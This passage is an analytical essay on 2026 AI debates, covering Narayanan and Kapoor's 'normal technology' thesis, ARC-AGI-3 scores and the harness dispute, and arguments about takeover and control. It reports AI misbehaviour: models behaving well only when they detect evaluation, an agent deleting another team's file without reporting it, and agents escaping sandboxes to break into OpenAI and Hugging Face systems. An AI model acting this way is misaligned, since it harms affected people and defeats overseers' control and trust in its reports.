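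If agents do acquire that kind of judgment, the work that remains slow could still hold everything else up. Computer engineers calculate this with Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 80% of AI research a hundred times faster. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8. Making the AI ten times faster again raises this only to 5.0, but raising its share of the work to 99% at the original speed raises it to about 50. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of the work can't be hurried, such as waiting for chips, electricity or the results of real-world experiments. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but will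 not produce a fast takeoff.

They may be right about the explosion, but a 4.8-fold speedup would still fit five years of progress into about one. The organisations that are supposed to supervise AI would have to keep up.

Narayanan makes an important exception for a fully closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without people. He says that people must remain a bottleneck to stay in control, and that such a loop could break that control. He thinks regulators should concentrate on this loop, and he quotes an OpenAI statement that it isn't happening today and that the company should not pursue it until it can do so safely.

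### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. Both changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use, so the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than people think.

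They divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to organisations, habits and laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can improve suddenly, though they think researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. Products take longer to develop when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than twenty years because nobody could put half-trained cars on public roads. Much of what a firm knows is also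 unwritten, so a machine can't learn it by reading.

Adoption can look much faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In risky fields, caution slows adoption further. The software company Epic built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

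Electricity took the longest to spread. Productivity gains were hard to find for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and train people to work in new ways. Brooks found the same inertia in modern factories, where the standard controllers still imitate the electrical relays they replaced in 1968.

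The economic evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal and agrees with them about jobs. US GDP growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in occupations that looked easy to automate. Programming is the main exception on speed, where AI took over most of the typing at many companies within about a year. Programmers can test a model's output immediately and seldom need a regulator's permission to use it.

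Narayanan and Kapoor's critics worry about what happens later. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that it doesn't follow from a gradual start that AI is a normal technology. This doubt is reasonable. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the redesigning, write the training manual and answer the staff's questions, though it would still need outside approvals such as planning permission.

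Narayanan and Kapoor have become somewhat more explicit about this limit. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology, though they conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

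### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is largely separate from their argument about jobs. They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change one's surroundings). People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power because of better tools and knowledge. A highly capable system with no access to anything has very little power.

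Alignment researchers mostly assume that very capable systems will gain power, and try to make sure the systems use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep the systems from gaining power. They would give an AI access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving things without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of many people's jobs.

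Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have a commercial reason to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI doesn't work well enough to sell. Among self-driving car firms, the cautious Waymo did best, while Uber sold its unit and Cruise was due to close. But they admit that social media did not follow this pattern. People notice when a car crashes and know whom to blame, but researchers still argue about how much harm a social media feed does.

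Narayanan and Kapoor expect deceptive systems to be an engineering problem. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never get a more important job, and that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for deception. This works well for clumsy systems, but if a system behaves well because it detects that it is being evaluated, years of good conduct in minor jobs are weak evidence of how it would behave in an important one. Companies also have good reasons to give a useful agent slightly more access each month, so it could gain a great deal of power without seizing it. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and on this point it is mainly a prescription.

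Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can get far ahead of people who have AI to help them, except in a few fields like chess where speed is decisive. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution did not reward the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people owe this skill to training, data and tools, which keep improving.

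Recent results already cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the lead had been 20 points. A tie is consistent with people being close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, but if the bots pull well ahead, the prediction will have been wrong.

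### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They call this approach nonproliferation. They think such rules are nearly impossible to enforce, because the techniques are widely known and costs keep falling. The rules would also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw or theft could affect a whole economy. Similarly, computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

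They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for an advertisement or a fraud, but a mail filter can catch the fraud when it arrives. They would fund such defences, along with early warning systems and whistleblower protections, all of which would be useful whichever side is right about AI.

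Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about safety, and thinks the new risks justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of adoption. The four stages that delay AI's economic effects therefore give little protection against a criminal with a laptop.

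Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restricting AI depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. For years, security researchers have used programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find faults far faster than any person could. These tools are free to everyone, yet they strengthened defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds brought down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Governments could control nuclear weapons, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, they say, and rivals catch up within months.

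Delaying a release by even a few months may be worthwhile, as Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Resilience also seems more promising for protecting computers than for protecting people from disease, since a software company can send out a repair overnight, while a new vaccine takes months even when everything goes well. But resilience needs funding, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it underwhelming. They say the government finds it easier to issue dramatic orders to a few companies than to do patient work across many agencies.

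They also acknowledge that the two policies conflict. Open models and wider access would help to prevent a few companies from controlling everything, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one appeared. Someone who thinks a superintelligence is even moderately likely has good reason to reject open models and wider access while accepting the rest of their programme.

### Extinction, law and physics

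Even if containment failed and a superintelligent machine aimed to eliminate people, Marcus's question of how everyone would die would still be hard to answer. People live on every continent, on remote islands and in submarines. A plague that killed 99% of them would leave about 80 million. The machine would also need workers to run the power stations and chip factories, so killing them before it had replacements would be foolish.

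Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can say which moves a top chess program will make, but anyone can predict that it will win. This is a fair point about chess, where both sides start with the same pieces, but a program that starts without its queen and rooks can lose to a decent club player. A machine that starts without hands, money or legal rights has a similar handicap, and the dispute is over how far intelligence could make up for it. Brooks objects to debates in which people answer every practical difficulty by saying that a superintelligence would be too clever to be stopped by it. No evidence could count against claims about such a machine, which he compares to magic.

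None of this bears on Carlsmith's scenario, in which people could survive and still lose control for good.

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, makes a broader argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He calls AGI an unscientific myth that combines three mistaken beliefs: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have goals and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* gives his practical reasons. A data centre can't repair itself or generate its own electricity, and it can't act in the physical world without robots. When a program misbehaves, as the boat-racing program did when it circled for points, its makers can reprogram it. AI is also a collection of applications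 that existing institutions already supervise. For example, copyright law covers the collection of training data, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can oversee AI in medicine.

Few of the people Mueller criticises need such extreme claims. Most definitions of AGI ask for roughly human breadth, and Carlsmith's scenario requires systems that can outmanoeuvre people, which is well short of omnipotence. A program without hands can pay people to act for it, or deceive them. Reprogramming works only if somebody notices the fault in time and still controls the machine. Mueller is right that sector-by-sector law can handle many ordinary harms, because regulators can find a hospital or a drug company and revoke its licence. The FDA can refuse to approve an unreliable diagnostic program, but it can do little about a program that breaks into a hospital's network from another country.

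AI still faces physical limits in 2026, because every data centre depends on people to run and repair it. But that protection will weaken as companies build robots that can do the same work.

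## What tests show about the distance between machines and people

How soon machines could run their own data centres depends on how far they are from doing what people do. Tests are the most direct evidence of this, but a high score can mislead because it may come from practice that doesn't help the machine with anything else. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to address this problem.

### Skill and learning

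Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of a system's intelligence, because developers can program the skill in or train the system on enough examples. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every person alive and still be unable to play on a board of another size. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises this as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" By Chollet's measure, if two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.

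His first puzzles used small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule, such as "recolour the largest shape", and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test, 913 teams competed on these puzzles in 2020 and the winner solved about 20%. AI systems continued to do poorly until 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did much better. A second version followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes.

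The foundation believes that models have since had practice with such puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat the cycle millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC's files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt had not named the test or explained which number stood for which colour.

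### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of 135 games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

The designers tried to prevent players from winning through prior knowledge. They allowed only ideas they consider basic to every human mind, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numerals and conventions like green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Pressing keys at random almost never works beyond the first level. The public can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation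 uses half of these to test commercial models and half for its competition.

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and each person saw a game only once. The foundation kept a game in the test if at least two people finished it, which is why it says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3.

This is true of people as a group but not of a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players finished the whole game in only 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another.

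### How the scoring works

A player can finish a level by understanding it or by blundering about until something works. To tell these apart, the foundation counts actions. Suppose the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*. If the AI is slower than the baseline, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

With a baseline of 20 actions, an AI that takes 50 scores (20/50)² = 0.16, or 16%. Without the square it would score 40%, which the designers thought too generous. An AI that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap. The cap keeps one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. The foundation stops the AI once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. Only actions in the game count, so the AI has unlimited time to think between moves.

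Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice, and so on up to five, for a total weight of 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15 ≈ 47%

The overall score is the average across games.

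The foundation originally used the second-best player on each level as its baseline. In April 2026 it switched to the median player among those who completed the level, leaving out everyone who gave up. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point. A score of 100% now means playing as efficiently as the typical successful player on every level of every game, which very few people could do. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

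### From half a percent to a hundred

At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. The foundation stops an AI at five times the baseline, which means any completed level earns at least 4%. So the model completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. It couldn't work out what the games were about, so its efficiency hardly affected the score.

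In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model from a generation that could refute a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra, wrote its own equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

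GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The table below combines figures from ARC Prize, OpenAI and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's annual results.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Maker's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
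| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Three companies passed 97% within about ten weeks, so the result doesn't depend on a trick known only to OpenAI.

The result also contradicted a prediction by the test's builders. Before the launch, they expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after learning to finish the games, because machines would need far more trial and error first. ARC Prize now reports that this holds only for brute-force methods. Leading models either fail to grasp a game or play it about as efficiently as people do. In the maker's harness, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

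Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. It recorded in shorthand where each object was, which control moved it and which steps remained. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a plan for three moves with two coloured mechanisms. This is much closer to building a small model of the game than to trying keys at random. It is also a modest success at predicting what an action will do before taking it, which Yann LeCun thinks LLMs are badly suited to, although the game worlds are tiny and follow fixed rules.

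### The dispute over the harness

The standard harness is the same for every company's model and requires the model to decide what to write down for its next turn. The maker's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the private reasoning behind each move and condenses long histories into summaries.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this makes such a difference. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames, and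 some levels take around 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Astra was a very large advance on Sol, but many news reports compared the two unfairly, setting Astra's 99.9% with its maker's harness beside Sol's 7.8% without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made the same mistake. Without that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold rise over Sol in under two months. A fair comparison with the harness is harder, because OpenAI tried its two settings on Sol only with the public games, which are easier. If the settings had helped as much on the private games, Sol would have scored about 22% there, against Astra's 99.9%.

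The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since they all play under the same conditions, but the maker's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people. None of the people in San Francisco had to write a note after every move and then forget their reasons for the move, and most would presumably have done much worse if they had.

ARC Prize has reasons not to accept just any harness. Before the launch, its researchers tried one that a team at Duke University had built with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained much of the insight needed for the first game, and that insight didn't help in the second, so a score obtained this way partly reflects the engineers' work.

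In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge about it, but he accepted general settings that any customer can switch on. Retained reasoning and summaries are such settings, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, so the 99.9% is legitimate by Chollet's rule. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should also succeed in the standard harness, which no model had done by December.

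ARC Prize's figures support the view that memory was the main obstacle. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% when set to reason privately a little before each move and 35.2% with private reasoning turned off, possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which this harness carries forward. The setting hardly mattered in the maker's harness, where Astra scored 96.7% even with private reasoning turned off.

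### What an action count leaves out

In Chollet's theory, a system deserves less credit for a skill if it started with a lot of relevant knowledge, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gains inside the game. The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless, but they can't be sure they succeeded, because the method they suspect developers of using on the puzzles would also work on games. A company could have a model invent thousands of small games and practise on them. People also bring relevant experience from years of handling objects and, in many cases, playing video games. Nobody has a good way to measure a model's prior experience and a person's on the same scale.

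Some results suggest that success on ARC tests can be rather specialised. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, at 78.1% on the second, harder set of puzzles but only 5.8% on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. A person who could solve four-fifths of those puzzles would be unlikely to do so badly on the games.

Engineers can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It used an openly available model that had never trained on the test games and ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system's agents tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable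 programs in files. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than one breakthrough. This score is higher than Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, but by Chollet's rule it measures a system built for these games, so it is weaker evidence of general intelligence.

The count of actions also leaves out the cost of the thinking between them. Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, mostly for their time. It estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Joscha Bach's complaint that language models use enormous resources on simple problems therefore still applies to a model that plays better than most people.

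### The results of 4 December

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Entrants have to publish their methods, and their systems run offline on limited hardware, so the prizes reward open solutions that need little computing power. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest on the second set of puzzles with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that four teams passed 85%. The best entry in the games contest scored 72.56%, and that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

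The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The test is meant to measure what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Leading models will probably do badly on it at first, but a low score at launch will be weak evidence of a large gap because the designers choose tasks that current models fail. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap that the series measures as "definitionally a moving target". How long each test lasts before models do well on it is more informative. The first set of puzzles lasted about five years, the second less than a year and a half, and the games less than six months.

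### Mathematics and forecasting

The foundation wrote in March that reasoning models could automate any field if the model already contains enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, and by the end of 2026 machines had advanced further in it than nearly anyone had expected.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Generations of leading mathematicians had tried to prove it.

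The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes on his blog that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify both. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities with similar formulas. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has more than two billion billion terms. Students learn a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. If a method uses only additions and multiplications, the number of them it needs grows faster than every fixed power of the table's size.

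These proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs only recombine what they have read. They required steps that were in no textbook, and a machine came up with the one for VP ≠ VNP. The proofs do recombine known techniques to some extent, but so do proofs by people. The Riemann proof is less clear evidence about machines working alone, because a mathematician took part.

Both problems were famous, and people had stated them precisely long before, so it doesn't follow that machines can do everything a mathematician does. Mathematicians also choose which questions deserve years of work, and no proof checker can evaluate that choice. Faisal reports the ARC Prize team's view of the year, that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

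Forecasting is a better test of judgement where answers can't be checked right away. When a model predicts an election or a central bank's decision, nobody can verify the answer for weeks or months, and it can't be in the training data because the event hasn't happened. The statistical tie in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison therefore suggests that the best bots are now about as good as professionals at this kind of judgement.

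Forecasting tournaments still suit machines in some ways. The organisers write clear questions with definite deadlines, while an adviser in a ministry must first notice that something is worth forecasting. Developers can also train a model on thousands of old questions whose answers are known. But professional forecasters are much better than most people at this work, so bots that tie with them are well above the human average.

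### Guesses, losses and long jobs

Models that can prove famous theorems still state false things with confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate." Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share to which it gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a rate of 59% in November. If it had answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, for example, it would have given wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and said it didn't know the answers to about 16.

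This is a serious fault in a model that people rely on for facts. But it isn't a general limit on machines, because Artificial Analysis had measured a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon a few weeks earlier. This suggests that a developer can train a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Gemini 4 Argon guesses least, but the table above shows it well behind GPT-6.2 Astra at learning games in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness.

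The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's measure put Astra's rate at 4.2% in September, while Artificial Analysis found 51% on its questions, down from 92% for the previous model. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who looked for a description of OpenAI's measure and found "barely any details about the evaluation".

Astra's broader results from Artificial Analysis were mixed. The firm's Intelligence Index averages many tests, and on the version used at the launch, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, even though its ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times as high. It improved at long pieces of knowledge work but got worse at a set of tasks chosen for their economic value. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the old score is not a final measure of Astra.

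Running a business takes skills that short tests miss. In December Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, reported that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours, just over three days, and that all 15 lost money. Many new businesses with capable human owners lose money for much longer than that. The losses would show a gap between machines and people only if people running the same businesses for the same length of time lost less.

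Other evidence about long jobs is more convincing. The best model tested before Astra seldom reached professional quality on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested soon gave up their most ambitious aims. In both cases the agents had clear advantages, including speed and wide knowledge, but could not keep the quality of a large piece of work high enough until the end. These results are some months old and the field moves quickly, but unlike games on a grid, the tasks resemble paid work.

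### Which claims of a large gap hold up

Machines no longer always need far more trial and error than people to learn an unfamiliar task. Chollet treated that need as the main difference between machines and people, but Astra learned without it under conditions he accepts. Gary Marcus's related claim, that neural networks fail outside their training data, is now too broad. The private games were supposed to resemble nothing that a model had seen, and several models mastered them. Marcus can still point out that every rule in the games is fixed and that a player can discover it by pressing keys. A car on a public road may encounter a situation whose rules it can't safely learn by experiment.

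The claim that machines can't have original ideas is false in mathematics. It is still an open question in other fields, and ARC-AGI-4 may provide some evidence. If Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind is right that scientific leaps begin with physical intuition, success in mathematics may not carry over to physics.

The claim that has held up best is Melanie Mitchell's, that machines' abilities are uneven in ways that people's are not. A person who could prove VP ≠ VNP would know when to say "I don't know", and could probably learn a simple game without special help remembering why she made her last move. Because of this unevenness, no single number can express the distance between machines and people. Nor can an employer assume that a model that is brilliant at one task will be adequate at the next, as one often can with a person.

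The dispute over the harness strengthens the claim that machines don't keep learning as people do. Astra learned each game quickly when software preserved its reasoning, but playing the games didn't change its underlying network. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't reflect whether a system carries lessons from one game to another, so a system could get a perfect score while starting every game from scratch. A test of lasting learning would have to run for weeks and check whether the system kept getting better at the job.

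These results don't test LeCun's claim about the physical world, where a robot clearing his dinner table has to react while a glass is tipping over. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that wait for the player in order to test reasoning rather than reflexes, and proving theorems and making forecasts don't require a body.

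## Whether a machine must think like a person to be dangerous

A machine that lacks ordinary human abilities, such as clearing a dinner table, may still be able to do harm, such as breaking into a bank. Many people nevertheless find the gap between machine and human thinking reassuring. John Browne, a former chief executive of BP, said around 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI* that if a machine with general, human-like intelligence is impossible, "many concerns about AI evaporate".

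Browne's own views suggest that a powerful machine with the wrong objective could be dangerous even if it doesn't think like a person. He agrees with Nick Bostrom that the gravest risk is a machine that pursues a set objective at the expense of everything else. He also calls today's AI systems some of the most powerful tools people have built, even though they think in "distinctly non-human-like ways".

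### Competence and the wrong objective

Influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people a year without thinking, so harm in general doesn't require a human-like mind. But a virus can't plan a way around a vaccine and can only mutate at random. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell worry about machines that could work out how to get past any safeguard people put in place.

People who worry about general AI argue that the danger comes from competence combined with an objective that leaves out something people care about. A machine can have both without emotions, consciousness or a human way of learning. Russell compares the problem to being granted a wish that everything you touch will turn to gold.

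In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, described a similar case, in which an AI is told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. Hinton is only partly reassured by this, because a system can understand what people meant without caring about it. He says the main concern of AI systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

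Unfamiliar thinking may also make failures harder to foresee. People predict each other largely by imagining what they would do themselves. A manager who asks a new employee to free up some disk space doesn't add that she shouldn't delete another team's work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent with that job deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Developers also can't simply look inside a model to see what it will do. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the companies admit they don't know exactly how their models think. Strange weaknesses could also make a dangerous machine fail, but nobody can count on them appearing at the right moment.

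Russell proposes making machines uncertain about their objectives, which doesn't require making them more human. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and will switch the machine off if it isn't, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. A machine that aims only to do what she wants therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. It would gain nothing by letting her decide if it were certain of its objective. The argument works only if the machine has its owner's goals and treats her judgement as better than its own, which is hard to guarantee when its goals come from training.

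### What taking control would require

LeCun has a better argument than the claim that machines don't think like people. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. 박 reported that he also said it doesn't understand the real world well enough. Taking control of a country would require planning for months or years, anticipating what soldiers and officials will do, and keeping the electricity on. A machine without common sense would probably make a mistake that gave people a chance to stop it.

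This reply is about what machines can do, however they do it. It therefore avoids the mistake in Browne's inference, but it is reassuring only as long as machines lack the relevant abilities. A machine also needs much less ability to cause a disaster than to take control, and poor common sense makes an accident more likely even though it makes a takeover less likely to succeed.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, is equally dismissive of a takeover. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. He may well be right, but Russell and Bostrom don't predict resentment. Kaplan worries more about agents than about chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark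 but can't bite, and he takes near-term risks such as cyberattacks seriously.

A biology trial gives some support to the view that knowledge on a screen doesn't easily turn into ability in the physical world. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the whole set, compared with five of the 76 without it.

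The result was reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, but laboratory work still takes the same manual skill, so it is hard to say how a repeat with current models would turn out. The trial is even weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might get more out of a model's knowledge. It is not evidence about hacking, which is done entirely on a computer.

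### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they set up an unauthorised message board, shared what they discovered, and broke into both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

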